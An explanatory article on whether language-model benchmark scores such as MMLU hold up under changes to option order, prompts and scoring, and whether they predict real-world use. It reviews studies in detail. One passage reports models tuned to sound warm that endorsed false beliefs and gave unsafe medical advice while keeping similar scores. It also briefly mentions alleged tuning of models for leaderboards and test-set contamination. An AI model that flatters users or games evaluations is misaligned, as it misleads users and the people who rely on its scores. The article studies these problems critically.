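# Do AI benchmark scores hold up when the test changes, and do they predict performance in real use?

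## What a benchmark score is and what it is taken to show

A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text and produces text, such as answers to questions or computer code. People who build, buy or regulate these models compare them largely by their results on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, with a rule for scoring the answers. The score is usually the percentage of items a model gets right, and a leaderboard ranks models by score. Developers publish scores when they release a model, and readers tend to assume that a model with a higher score is more useful.

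MMLU, short for Massive Multitask Language Understanding, is among the best-known benchmarks. It has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), which introduced it, reported that crowd workers without special training scored 34.5%, compared with 25% for blind guessing. Leading models now score above 90%, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review that over 100 experts helped prepare for governments.

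### From an item to a rank

An MMLU item consists of a question, four options and a key that says which option is correct. Here is an invented one in the same form:

> Which of these planets takes the longest to turn once on its axis?
> A. Mercury
> B. Venus
> C. Mars
> D. Jupiter
> Answer:

Evaluators have to decide how to present a benchmark's questions to a model. MMLU comes with five extra questions per subject, which evaluators often include in the prompt with their answers to show the model what is wanted. They can also leave the examples out, add an instruction, or ask the model to reason first. *An In-depth Look at Gemini's Language Abilities* (2023), an outside test of Google's Gemini models, ran MMLU with five plain examples and again with five worked examples and the words "Let's think step by step". Google's own team had generated several responses to each question and chosen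 among them. The outside testers skipped that step because of its cost, so their scores and Google's came from different procedures. Evaluators also choose the order of the answer options, and changing it can change which model ranks first.

The evaluator must then decide what counts as the model's answer. In generation scoring, the evaluator takes the answer from the text the model writes; for the plain examples, the Gemini testers took the first character. In likelihood scoring, as *Chain of Thought Still Thinks Fast* (2024) describes it, the evaluator supplies the question, the options and the opening of an answer sentence, computes the probability the model gives to "A", "B", "C" and "D" as the next word, and takes the most probable letter as the answer. The two methods can score the same model differently. If B is correct, a model that writes "The answer is B" fails a strict first-character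 rule, because the first character is T, but may still pass under likelihood scoring.

Each answer earns 1 if it matches the key and 0 otherwise, and a model's score is the average of these marks. The score depends on the choice of how to average. MMLU's subjects differ in size, so averaging over all questions gives large subjects more weight than averaging the subject scores does. Sorting the models by score gives the ranking.

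The harness is the software and settings that do all this, and a configuration is one particular choice of settings. MMLU's rules leave most settings open, which makes scores from different evaluators "deceptively difficult to compare" (*Chain of Thought Still Thinks Fast*).

### Three claims that rest on one number

Suppose a model scores 80% on a benchmark. The most modest claim is that it answered 80% of those items correctly under that configuration. People usually also claim that it would do about as well on similar items, and so "knows" medicine or "can do" mathematics. Many go on to say that it will be useful in practice, to a doctor or a software company. Each claim needs more evidence than the one before it.

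Even the modest claim can fail, since answer keys and grading software can be wrong. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) examined GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. For a problem about popsicles and ice cream bars that cost seven dollars in total, they found that the grading software accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". Such errors affect some models more than others. They report that the model DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from the bottom on GSM8K before the benchmark was revised and second from the top afterward.

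Truong and colleagues used a statistical method to find faulty benchmark items. If all items test one ability, models that get one item right should tend to get the others right too, so an item that breaks this pattern is worth checking. They ranked the items of nine benchmarks by how far each departed from the pattern, and reviewers checked the 50 most suspicious in each benchmark. For GSM8K, 42 of the 50 were faulty.

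Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a widely read annual survey of the field, misreports that result. It gives "invalid question rates" from 2% on MMLU's mathematics items to 42% on GSM8K, but these figures are counts out of the 50 most suspect questions, so 42% is not a measured error rate for GSM8K. Stanford AI Lab's *fantastic bugs*, the researchers' own summary, describes the numbers in the chart as numbers of invalid questions. An earlier hand check marked 88 of 997 items, or 9%, as ambiguous or wrongly keyed (the paper also gives a figure of about 5%). A separate check of the first 100 items found problems with about 30, but in roughly 28 of those the question and key were fine and the grader was at fault.

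### How much of a score is chance

A model that scores 80% on one set of items would score a little more or less on another set of the same kind. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items as a random sample from a much larger pool of possible items, which allows the use of ordinary sampling statistics. The standard error, the typical size of the chance error in a score, is

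SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

where p is the share of right answers and n the number of items. For 80% on 100 items this is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04, or 4 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval reaches 1.96 standard errors to either side, here from about 72% to 88%. With 14,000 items the standard error falls to 0.34 points and the interval runs from 79.3% to 80.7%.

The difference between two models' scores is less certain than either score alone. If each score has a standard error of 4 points, the difference has a standard error of √(4² + 4²) = 5.7 points, and a lead of less than about 11 points could be luck. The error is smaller when both models answered the same items, because models tend to miss the same hard ones and that part of the error cancels. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' marks, the standard error of the difference is 4 points. Miller also warns that related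 items can make a score look more precise than it is. MGSM, a mathematics benchmark, has 2,500 items, but these are 250 problems translated into several languages. Allowing for that roughly doubled the standard error in his data, from 0.86 to 1.62 points.

The standard error formula accounts only for chance in which questions were sampled. Stanford HAI puts the effect of changing the prompt on MMLU scores at around 4% to 5%, more than ten times the standard error for a benchmark of that size. A published score with a small error bar may therefore still change by several points in a harness that uses a different prompt.

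### How far two rankings agree

When a test changes, the scores may all fall without changing the order of the models. Kendall's tau measures how closely two rankings agree. If one test ranks four models A, B, C, D and another ranks them A, C, B, D, five of the six pairs are in the same order in both rankings and one pair, B and C, is reversed. Tau is the number of agreeing pairs minus the number of reversed pairs, divided by the total number of pairs, so here it is (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67. It equals 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones.

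The share of reversed pairs is easier to interpret than tau. If there are no ties, it is (1 − tau) / 2, which here is one pair in six. At a tau of 0.8, one pair in ten is reversed. Tau does not reflect where in the ranking a swap occurs or how far apart the scores were. A swap of first and second place counts the same as a swap of third and fourth, although only the first swap matters to a buyer who just wants the best model.

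### What the items measure

Data on chance error cannot show whether MMLU's law items measure knowledge of law. Social scientists call this kind of quantity a construct, meaning that nobody can measure it directly, as they can height. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. Extending a result from these items to similar items depends on construct validity, because someone has to say how the items are similar. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a classic check: scores on several mathematics benchmarks should agree with one another, and the pattern of agreement should distinguish them from tests of other abilities.

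*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how a score can fail to show what it is taken to show. AIME is a mathematics exam that people sit without calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's AIME score would not predict its results on problems with larger numbers, where language models struggle.

Their paper is the largest review of the question. They started with 46,114 papers from the proceedings of six leading conferences, three covered from 2018 to 2024 and three from 2020 to 2024. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and screening with GPT-4o mini, a small language model, left 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers read those and kept 445, each of which introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. For each benchmark, the reviewers filled in a questionnaire on what it was meant to measure,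 what tasks it used, how they were scored and what its authors claimed.

| What the reviewers looked for | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| A definition of what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| A contested definition, among those that gave one | 47.8% |
| Complete real-world tasks | under 10% |
| At least some items drawn at random | 17.1% |
| Uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
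| Evidence that the benchmark is a valid measure | 53.4% |

These counts cover only what the papers report, and a paper that never argues that its benchmark is valid may still contain a good test. The percentages are also rough, because most papers had one main reviewer, and where two people reviewed the same paper their agreement was moderate (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). The search did not cover benchmarks that companies released without peer review. The 16.0% is harder to dismiss, because it takes little judgment to see whether a paper reports an error bar. The 17.1% matters for the standard error itself, which assumes random sampling that most benchmark makers did not do.

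Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K a generally valid test of grade-school mathematics. They object mainly when people treat it as a test of general logical reasoning.

### Contamination and saturation

As benchmarks age, they become prone to contamination, which means that their items or answers appear in a model's training data. This can happen without any intent to cheat, because developers train on text from the internet, where many benchmarks are published. A model may then recall an answer that it could not have worked out, in which case its score overstates how well it would do on new items. According to Bengio and colleagues, most developers neither track nor disclose contamination.

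A benchmark is saturated when models score too close to the maximum to be told apart. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) require both that the top models be statistically indistinguishable and that their scores be close to the best level the benchmark seems to allow. If the top scores cluster at a low level, the benchmark is stagnant rather than saturated, and a new kind of model may separate the scores again. They found that nearly half of 60 benchmarks were saturated, and that older benchmarks were saturated more often.

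The "nearly half" figure depends on how their formula counts test items. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, they used the square root of the number of items, so 10,000 items count as 100. When they used the full number, the benchmarks kept almost the same order from least to most saturated, but only 18.3% stayed in the same grade on the five-grade scale. The number of items matters because it affects whether close scores can be told apart. MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, has more than 12,000 items with ten options each. Stanford HAI describes its leaders as tightly clustered, with the top 15 models between 87% and 91%. The ordinary formula gives a standard error of about 0.3 points, so the first and fifteenth models are clearly different, but many neighbours in the list are not.

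Stanford HAI also complains that developers prompt their models in nonstandard ways and that some models do worse in independent tests than in their makers' reports. Critics accused Meta of tuning special variants of Llama 4 for leaderboards and of possibly training on test items, which Meta disputed. Stanford HAI also objects that hard tests quickly become too easy. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software engineering tasks, the best model went from about 60% of the human baseline in 2024 to nearly 100% in 2025. Even so, Stanford HAI treats company-reported scores as accurate in the survey's charts.

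### From the test to the world

The claim that a model will be useful depends on external validity, the degree to which a result holds for people, tasks and settings other than those tested. A benchmark could measure medical knowledge perfectly and still be a poor predictor of how well a model responds to a worried patient who mentions only half of their symptoms.

Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the failure of pre-release tests to reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the real world. Tests tend to overstate usefulness, because real tasks are messier than test items, and they can miss dangers that appear only in use. Bengio and colleagues attribute the gap to benchmarks that do not measure what they are supposed to, the weak link between scores and behaviour after release, and the variety of uses, which testers cannot fully foresee.

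Its most telling example is a set of models that researchers trained further to sound warm. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the more reliable versions. The experiment shows that two models with similar scores can differ a great deal in a way that matters to users, though one experiment cannot show how common such cases are. Testing in a more realistic setting might reveal such differences, but only 31.2% of the papers reviewed by Bean and colleagues compared their benchmark with one.

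## Reordering the answer options in MMLU

Reordering the options in a multiple-choice question doesn't change which answer is right, so if it changes a model's score, part of that score reflects something other than knowledge of the subject. *When Benchmarks are Targets* (Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues, 2024) examined whether such changes also alter the ranking of models. The team, at Saudi Arabia's National Center for AI, ran 11 models under more than 22 settings, mostly on MMLU, which has 14,042 test questions.

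The 11 models were phi-2, two sizes of Yi, two versions of Mistral-7b, and three sizes of Llama 2, each in a plain and a chat-tuned version. The number in a name such as Yi-34b is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values adjusted during training. All of these models are now several generations old, so their results are of historical interest.

Most of the changes were perturbations, meaning small changes to an item or its presentation that should not affect the right answer or the difficulty. The team shuffled the options, put every right answer in the same position, replaced the letters A to D with other symbols, reworded the prompt and changed the scoring method.

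### Three scoring methods on one question

Alzahrani and colleagues compared three forms of likelihood scoring. The earlier question about which planet turns most slowly, with the options A. Mercury, B. Venus, C. Mars and D. Jupiter, can serve as an example.

| Method | What the prompt contains | What the evaluator compares |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol | The question and the four lettered options | The probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" |
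| Hybrid | The question and the four lettered options | The probabilities of "Mercury", "Venus", "Mars" and "Jupiter" |
| Cloze | The question without the list of options | The probabilities of the same four names |

Hybrid and cloze scoring adjust for answer length, because the probability of a phrase is the product of the probabilities of its words. If every word has a probability of 0.5, a one-word answer gets 0.5 and an equally plausible three-word answer gets 0.125.

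Symbol scoring is the usual method for MMLU. A tendency to pick B would help a model on this question, since Venus is option B. Under cloze scoring, the model never sees the letters or the list of options, so that tendency can't affect its score. But the model also can't compare the options, and scores are much lower.

### Position bias and token bias

Token bias and position bias can make a model's answers depend on how the options are laid out. A model with token bias gives one letter a high probability regardless of the option beside it. (A token is a word or piece of a word that a model handles as a unit.) A model with position bias favours an option because of its place in the list. Either bias makes the model more likely to answer correctly when the right answer has the favoured letter or position, and less likely when it doesn't.

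Researchers detect this with a measure called RStd, the standard deviation of recalls. The recall for A is the share of questions with right answer A that the model gets right, and likewise for B, C and D. *Look at the Text* (2024) gives the formula:

RStd = √( [(r_A − r̄)² + (r_B − r̄)² + (r_C − r̄)² + (r_D − r̄)²] / 4 )

Here r̄ is the average of the four recalls. A model with no preference should do about equally well on all four groups and have an RStd near zero, provided the benchmark's makers placed the right answers at random. MMLU is close to that, with A the right answer for 23% of questions and D for 27%.

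Llama2-7b-chat, an extreme case, scored 30.8% when every right answer was at A, 69.4% at B, 50.1% at C and 28.2% at D. The standard deviation of those four scores is 16.6, close to the RStd of 16.1 that Alzahrani and colleagues report for the model on unaltered MMLU. Yi-34b's four scores ranged only from 66.2% to 78.1%, and its RStd was 5.2.

RStd does not separate token bias from position bias, because on an ordinary test the letter A is also the first position. Experiments in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023) suggested that token bias was the main cause and that position bias varied more between models and tasks. Alzahrani and colleagues repeated one of those experiments, reordering the options while keeping each one's letter attached. RStd fell by 9 points for Llama2-70b-chat and rose by 15 for Llama2-7b, and they judged the experiment inconclusive.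 They then used rare symbols with no natural order, such as § and ü, and shuffled either the symbols or the option texts, but the bias again changed unpredictably. They report that they could not measure how much each bias contributes.

### What moved the ranking

The eleven models form 55 pairs. The table uses accuracies from the paper's appendix to compare each altered run with ordinary symbol scoring on the full MMLU. None of these runs included worked examples in the prompt.

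| Change | Change in models' scores, in points | Pairs reversed | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject name removed from the prompt | −0.6 to +0.3 | 1 | 0.96 |
| "Correct Answer:" instead of "Answer:" | −0.4 to +1.4 | 2 | 0.93 |
| Options shuffled, letters attached | −9.7 to −1.3 | 3 | 0.89 |
| Hybrid scoring | −16.6 to −4.0 | 8 | 0.71 |
| Rare symbols for A to D | −24.6 to −2.8 | 10 | 0.64 |
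| Common symbols ($, &, #, @) for A to D | −22.6 to −2.1 | 11 | 0.60 |
| Cloze scoring | −24.1 to −1.0 | 13 | 0.53 |
| Every right answer at A | −19.3 to +24.6 | 15 | 0.45 |
| Every right answer at B | −11.4 to +23.0 | 13 | 0.53 |
| Every right answer at C | −5.5 to +18.7 | 13 | 0.53 |
| Every right answer at D | −18.4 to +4.3 | 4 | 0.85 |

Alzahrani and colleagues report in their abstract that models moved up to eight places in the ranking. Llama2-7b-chat did rise eight places, from tenth to second, when every right answer was at B. But Llama2-7b rose ten places, from last to first, when every right answer was at A. The researchers nonetheless list Llama2-7b among the stable models, which they say never moved more than one or two ranks. Yi-6b fell from third to seventh with rare symbols and to eighth with cloze scoring. The researchers suspected that the model had overfitted to the benchmark's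 usual style, but they could not check because its training data is not public.

Yi-34b, the leader on ordinary MMLU, came first in ten of the eleven altered runs. In the other, where every correct answer was placed at A, it came second, 0.2 points behind the leader. Someone looking for the best of the 11 models would therefore nearly always have picked Yi-34b, but the rankings would have been a much less reliable guide for choosing among the middle-ranked models.

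The fixed-position runs are also unlike any benchmark in use, because they put every right answer in the same position, such as B. They expose a model's bias toward certain positions well, but they exaggerate how much that bias distorts scores on an ordinary leaderboard, where right answers are spread over the four positions and much of the gain and loss cancels out.

Changing the worked examples in the prompt had little effect on the model rankings. When the team replaced the usual examples with trivially easy ones, or with questions from other subjects, tau stayed between 0.89 and 0.96.

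One large reported drop comes from a faulty comparison. The team reported that every model lost between 12 and 28 points when given five examples whose answers all had the same letter. These runs covered only three MMLU subjects, but the team compared them with a baseline for all 57, which are easier on average. The appendix gives the right baseline, which uses the same three subjects and five ordinary examples. Of the 44 results, 41 are within 5 points of that baseline, and some of those are above it. Only Llama2-7b, when every example's answer was A, lost more than 10 points.

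### The shuffling result, recounted

The paper's main evidence on shuffling also comes from those three subjects: college chemistry, college mathematics and global facts. Some MMLU options, such as "Both A and B", stop making sense when the order changes, so the team edited these subjects by hand. Each subject has 100 questions, so the standard error for a score of 37% across all 300 is 2.8 points.

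That is large for this group of models, because only 4 points separated the fourth-ranked model from the eighth before the shuffle. Several models also scored barely above guessing. D was the right answer to 90 of the 300 questions, so a model that always chose D would have scored 30%, more than Llama2-7b's 29.3%.

Alzahrani and colleagues report an agreement of 0.564 between the model rankings before and after the shuffle, and call this a significant disagreement. Their measure is (tau + 1) / 2, which runs from 0 to 1, so 0.564 would mean that 24 of the 55 pairs of models had changed order. But in the ranks printed in their table, only 9 pairs change order and one pair is tied.

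Ranking the models by accuracy reverses 12 of the 55 pairs, which gives a tau of (43 − 12) / 55 = 0.564, so the printed figure is plain tau. So are the figures for fixed positions, replaced symbols and cloze scoring. The printed ranks differ from the ranks by accuracy because the table lists phi-2 as starting seventh, although its accuracy puts it fifth, and lists two models as ninth. The caption also gives Yi-6b's fall as five places, but the table shows six. These errors remain in the July 2024 text, which Alzahrani and colleagues posted as the final conference version.

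The mix-up affects the paper's conclusions, because the team counted a ranking change as major when the measure was 0.75 or lower. On the scale they defined, the shuffle scores 0.78, which is above the cut-off. Among the full-MMLU runs in the table above, only the one with every answer at A counts as major. The cut-off is arbitrary, so the other changes could still matter, but the paper's own rule doesn't support calling them major.

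The three-subject table gives some evidence that shuffling hurt Yi-6b, which lost 8.3 points and fell from third to ninth. That loss is about twice the standard error of the difference between two independent scores of this size. The error is probably smaller here because both runs used the same questions, but the paper does not give the per-question results needed to calculate it. Ten of the 12 reversed pairs involve Yi-6b or Llama2-13b-chat, which rose from tenth to fifth. The other models' changes are small enough to be due to chance.

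On the full benchmark, where chance error is far smaller, shuffling reversed only three pairs. This change was milder because each option kept its letter and only the order of the list changed. All 11 models still scored lower, although a harmless shuffle should have raised some scores and lowered others. An unfamiliar sequence such as C, A, D, B may have made the questions harder for the models. Their training data may also have included the questions in their original order.

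A newer result is consistent with that second explanation. *ABCD* (2026) reports that on the ten-option MMLU-Pro, many models scored highest with the original option order and substantially lower after even minor changes to the options' positions. The paper attributes this to reliance on position, but contamination could produce the same pattern.

### Newer models

*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeats the fixed-position test on MMLU with more recent models and measures the gap between each model's best and worst position. In the older study, that gap was 41 points for Llama2-7b-chat.

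| Model | Direct answer | Direct answer, five examples | Step-by-step reasoning | Step-by-step reasoning, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

Small models still strongly favor some answer options when they answer directly. Asking for reasoning before the answer usually shrinks the gap, and DeepSeek's models had almost no gap in their thinking mode, which produces long reasoning before each answer. Reasoning closes less of the gap outside English. With a step-by-step prompt, GPT-5.2's gap was 20.8 points on a Chinese version of MMLU.

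Random shuffling seems to matter even less for reasoning models. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) gave eight of them five-option questions from the US law school admission test and found that shuffling the options had no meaningful effect on accuracy. Two of the eight were small models that got only 57% and 63% of the larger question set right, so the result can't be explained only by scores being too high to change.

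Some of the older instability also came from how evaluators read the answers. In *Look at the Text*, the letter with the highest probability differed from the model's written answer 10.2% of the time for a Mistral model and 56.8% of the time for a Gemma model. Written answers from Gemma and Llama 2 showed less selection bias than letter probabilities, even after the probabilities were corrected for bias. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) similarly found that some of the sensitivity to prompt wording came from scoring. Rigid scoring rules often marked correct answers as wrong, and rankings were steadier when a language model judged the answers.

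Alzahrani and colleagues recommended hybrid scoring because it lowers RStd, from 16.1 to 3.5 for Llama2-7b-chat. But it did not make their rankings more stable under shuffling. On the three-subject test, tau was 0.53 with hybrid scoring and 0.56 with symbol scoring. A later comparison of many configurations found that scoring method matters more than option order.

### Rewording the questions

In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) changed the wording of questions rather than the order of the answer options. They had a language model write two new versions of each item, one that replaced words with synonyms and one that kept the words but rearranged the sentence, for example from active to passive. They then tested 23 models on the original and rewritten items from MMLU, SQuAD and AMEGA. In the 1,000 SQuAD questions they used, a model must find the answer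 in a Wikipedia passage. AMEGA has 135 open-ended clinical questions.

| Benchmark | Average fall with synonyms | Tau | Average fall with changed grammar | Tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (percentage points) | 7.7 | 0.98 | 1.6 | 0.99 |
| SQuAD (word overlap with the right answer, in points) | 3.4 | 0.93 | 2.7 | 0.87 |
| AMEGA (points out of 50) | 1.3 | 0.89 | 0.5 | 0.87 |

The 7.7-point fall on MMLU probably overstates how sensitive the models are to wording. In the paper's example, the right answer to a question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow changes from "Hierarchy of needs" to "Ladder of necessities". Only the first is the established name of his theory, so a well-read person might hesitate too. Rearranging the grammar, which keeps such terms intact, lowered scores far less.

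Kostić and colleagues also found that larger models lost more on MMLU, and concluded that greater size does not make a model more robust. Part of the difference arises because a model that scores near the guessing level of 25% has few points to lose. GPT-OSS-120b lost 9.7 of the 61 points it had above guessing (16%), while the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B lost 8.1 of its 38 (21%).

The paper interprets the lower tau on SQuAD and AMEGA as a sign that leaderboards for complex tasks are brittle. Those two tests also have far fewer questions than MMLU, so more of the change in their rankings could be due to chance. As an example of instability on SQuAD, the paper cites GPT-4.1-Nano, which fell from 8th to 12th after the synonym rewrite. Those ranks match the scores for similarity of meaning. On that measure, the four models that overtook it had all started within 0.4 points of it, so the fall is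 less serious than it sounds.

Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, a paper arguing that AI evaluations need an explicit theory of what they measure, treat wording as a source of bias in the score. Ordinary test theory takes a score to be true ability plus random error that averages out over many items. For language models they add a term:

score on item i = θᵢ + s(xᵢ) + εᵢ

Here θᵢ is the model's ability on the item, s(xᵢ) is the shift caused by the wording xᵢ, and εᵢ is random error. They assume that the shifts would average to zero over all natural wordings of a question. But a benchmark normally has only one wording per question, all written by the same people in a similar style. If that style suits a model, the shifts raise its score on item after item. Adding more items in that style shrinks the error bar but doesn't remove the bias.

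Jo and Wilson measured the size of these shifts by running seven small open models on eight short tasks, such as picking a rhyming word or spotting sarcasm. They tested each question with 20 alternative phrasings of its instructions, taken from a human-checked collection, and reordered the answer options if there were any. A model's score on the original wording differed from its average over the 20 alternatives by up to 15 points, and the direction varied by model. On the rhyming task, Llama-3B scored below its average on the original wording, while Qwen-7B scored above its average.

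A model's score on one wording can be far from its scores on equally reasonable wordings. Averaging over 20 phrasings doesn't give the model's true ability either, as Jo and Wilson acknowledge, because nobody knows the full range of natural wordings. In a smaller test of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, with five rewordings per question, scores differed by roughly 0 to 8 points on a film recommendation task and by somewhat more on graduate-level science questions.

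### When a change in score changes the order

Suppose model X leads model Y by g points, and a change to the test shifts X's score by s_X and Y's by s_Y. X's new lead is g + s_X − s_Y, so Y overtakes X only if s_Y − s_X is greater than g. If all the models' scores fall by the same amount, the ranking stays the same, even if the fall is large.

Changing a test can shift scores by many points while leaving most of the ranking intact. Rewriting MMLU with synonyms lowered GPT-OSS-120b's score from 86.1% to 76.4% and Qwen3-235B's from 85.5% to 76.1%, but GPT-OSS-120b still led. Alzahrani and colleagues found that switching from cloze to symbol scoring on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, raised the scores of ten of the 11 models by 13 to 29 points and reversed the order of only four pairs of models.

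Moving the right answers can change the models' ranking when some scores shift more than others. With every right answer at B, Llama2-7b-chat, which has 7 billion parameters, gained 23 points and overtook the 70-billion-parameter Llama2-70b, which gained 2. With every right answer at D, the two 7b Llama models each lost 18 points, but they were already in the last two places, so no other models overtook them.

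Whether a ranking changes depends as much on the original gaps between models' scores as on how far the scores shift. Cloze scoring narrowed the range of the 11 models' scores from 32 points to 9, so modest differences were enough to reorder them. On SQuAD, changing the grammar lowered scores less than changing the words did, but it changed the ranking more.

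## Twelve models scored under 26 configurations

Alzahrani and colleagues mostly changed one setting at a time and compared overall scores. Parupudi (2026), in *There Is No Neutral Harness*, combined three settings and recorded the result for every question, so readers can see which questions account for a change in ranking.

The study covers 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families. They have 3 billion to 70 billion parameters, and all had extra training to follow instructions. Each model answered the same 3,679 four-option items: 1,000 each from MMLU, ARC and HellaSwag, and 679 from TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. In HellaSwag, the model picks how a description of an everyday scene continues.

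### One item in the grid

Parupudi calls the set of configurations a fragility grid. It combines six orders of the answer options with four prompts, for 24 configurations with generation scoring, and adds two with likelihood scoring. The reference configuration keeps the original order, labels the options "A." to "D." and takes the answer from the text the model generates.

An item is robust for a model if the model gets it right under all 26 configurations or wrong under all 26. If the result changes even once, the item is fragile for that model.

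In the earlier question about which planet turns most slowly, the right answer, Venus, is at B in the original order and at A, B, D, D and C in the other five. Each order appears in four prompts, which label the options in the style "A.", "(A)", "A)" or "1.", and the model has to write a letter or a digit. The two likelihood configurations use cloze scoring, so the model gets only the question and the word "Answer:", and the evaluator takes the planet name to which the model gives the highest probability.

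Suppose a model picks "Venus" in all 24 prompts and in one of the two likelihood configurations, but gives "Jupiter" the highest probability in the other. The item counts as fragile, even though the model was right in 25 of the 26 configurations.

### Scores and winners

| Model | Reference score | Lowest | Highest | Right under all 26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-31b | 88.0% | 30.6% | 88.6% | 3.7% |
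| Llama3.3-70b | 83.2% | 52.0% | 83.2% | 19.6% |
| Gemma4-26b-a4b | 82.5% | 30.2% | 84.0% | 2.9% |
| Qwen3-30b-a3b | 82.2% | 51.4% | 83.5% | 17.2% |
| Gemma4-12b | 80.0% | 28.4% | 81.0% | 6.2% |
| Qwen3-14b | 79.9% | 55.9% | 80.4% | 21.5% |
| Qwen3-32b | 79.9% | 38.0% | 80.2% | 4.8% |
| Qwen3-4b | 74.7% | 39.8% | 75.4% | 9.5% |
| Gemma4-e4b | 69.9% | 28.9% | 70.5% | 5.5% |
| Llama3.1-8b | 64.1% | 45.8% | 64.5% | 15.8% |
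| Mixtral-8x7b | 62.9% | 47.6% | 66.1% | 12.2% |
| Llama3.2-3b | 54.7% | 39.5% | 60.8% | 10.0% |

Gemma4-31b, the best model on the reference leaderboard, also has the widest range of scores, from 31% to 89%. On average, 85% of the answers a model got right under the reference configuration became wrong under at least one other.

For ten of the 12 models, the reference score is within 1.5 points of the model's best score under any configuration, so changing the harness mostly lowered scores, as one would expect if many of the other configurations failed to elicit or parse answers that the models could give. Parupudi describes a single score as one draw from a wide band, and the reference score is an unusually high draw.

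The average Kendall's tau between the reference ranking and the others is 0.42, so about 29% of the 66 pairs of models change order. The lowest tau is −0.09, with slightly more than half of the pairs reversed. Four of the models rank first under at least one configuration.

| Configurations | End of the prompt | Winner | Winner's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels "A.", six orders | "Answer with the letter only:" | Gemma4-31b in all six | 87–89% |
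| Labels "(A)", six orders | "The correct option is" | Gemma4-31b in all six | 81–82% |
| Labels "A)", six orders | "Your choice:" | Gemma4-31b in four, Qwen3-14b in two | 74–75% |
| Labels "1.", six orders | "Answer (1-4):" | Qwen3-14b in all six | 60–63% |
| Likelihood, two versions | "Answer:" | Llama3.3-70b and Mixtral-8x7b, one each | 61% |

Gemma4-31b and Qwen3-14b took 24 of the 26 first places, usually by clear margins (medians of 181.5 and 98.5 items, respectively). In the other two configurations, Llama3.3-70b won by one item and Mixtral-8x7b by three, margins so small that chance could have decided them. Mixtral also loses its win if TruthfulQA is left out. Still, it competes for first place under likelihood scoring even though it ranks eleventh on the reference leaderboard.

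Shuffling the options hardly changed the winning scores. Replacing the letter labels with digits changed the winner in all six orders, and in the original order it lowered Gemma4-31b's score by at least 27 points. The letter and digit prompts also differ in their last line, though Parupudi presents them as a matched pair that differs in its labels. Only the letter prompt includes an instruction to answer with just the label, so the experiment can't show whether the digits or the missing instruction changed the winner.

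The paper's use of TruthfulQA has a smaller flaw. Parupudi built the items with the right answer first, and the paper states that five of the six option orders move that answer. But three of the six orders the paper lists leave the first option in place. Dropping TruthfulQA only lowers the average tau from 0.42 to 0.41.

### Why neighbouring models tie on robust items

Parupudi's central claim is that the order of ten of the 11 pairs of adjacent models on the reference leaderboard is "manufactured". These ten pairs have a gap in score on the full set of items, and fragile items account for an average of 95.7% of it. On the items that are robust for both models, five of the 11 pairs had identical results, four differed on a single item, and in the other two the differences cancelled out.

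The definition of a robust item makes this result almost inevitable. Two models can differ on a shared robust item only if one is right under all 26 configurations and the other is wrong under all 26. Neighbours have similar overall scores, and 26 attempts give a model many chances to be right by luck. Someone guessing independently among four options would be right at least once 99.9% of the time (1 − 0.75²⁶). A model's answers aren't independent guesses, but shuffling the options has a similar effect. Every option comes first in at least one of the six orders, so a model that always wrote "A" would get each item right in some orders and wrong in others, and would have no robust items.

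Parupudi's rule also discards good evidence. If one model gets an item right under all 26 configurations and a neighbouring model gets it right under only one, the rule counts the item as fragile, although it clearly favours the first model. Mixtral-8x7b outscored Llama3.2-3b under all 26 configurations, and Qwen3-32b outscored Qwen3-4b under 25, yet the rule classes both orders as manufactured.

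Little of the benchmark is independent of the harness. Neighbouring models shared between 72 and 336 robust items, or 2% to 9% of the total, so there is no large set of stable items on which to base a leaderboard.

The number of configurations that reverse a pair is more informative about which model is better. Five of the 11 pairs are separated by 1.3 points or less, a gap small enough to be chance, and they reversed under 10 to 21 configurations. The other six are separated by 2.2 to 8.2 points. Two of these are the nearly unanimous pairs just mentioned, but the other four reversed under 8 to 12 configurations, which is hard to explain by the sampling of items.

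The top pair, Gemma4-31b and Llama3.3-70b, is one of those four. Gemma4-31b finished first in 16 of the 18 configurations with lettered options and second to Qwen3-14b in the other two, so it beat Llama3.3-70b in all 18. Llama3.3-70b scored higher in the other eight configurations, which must be the six with digits and the two with likelihood scoring. Option order never changed which of the two scored higher.

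### What likelihood scoring changes

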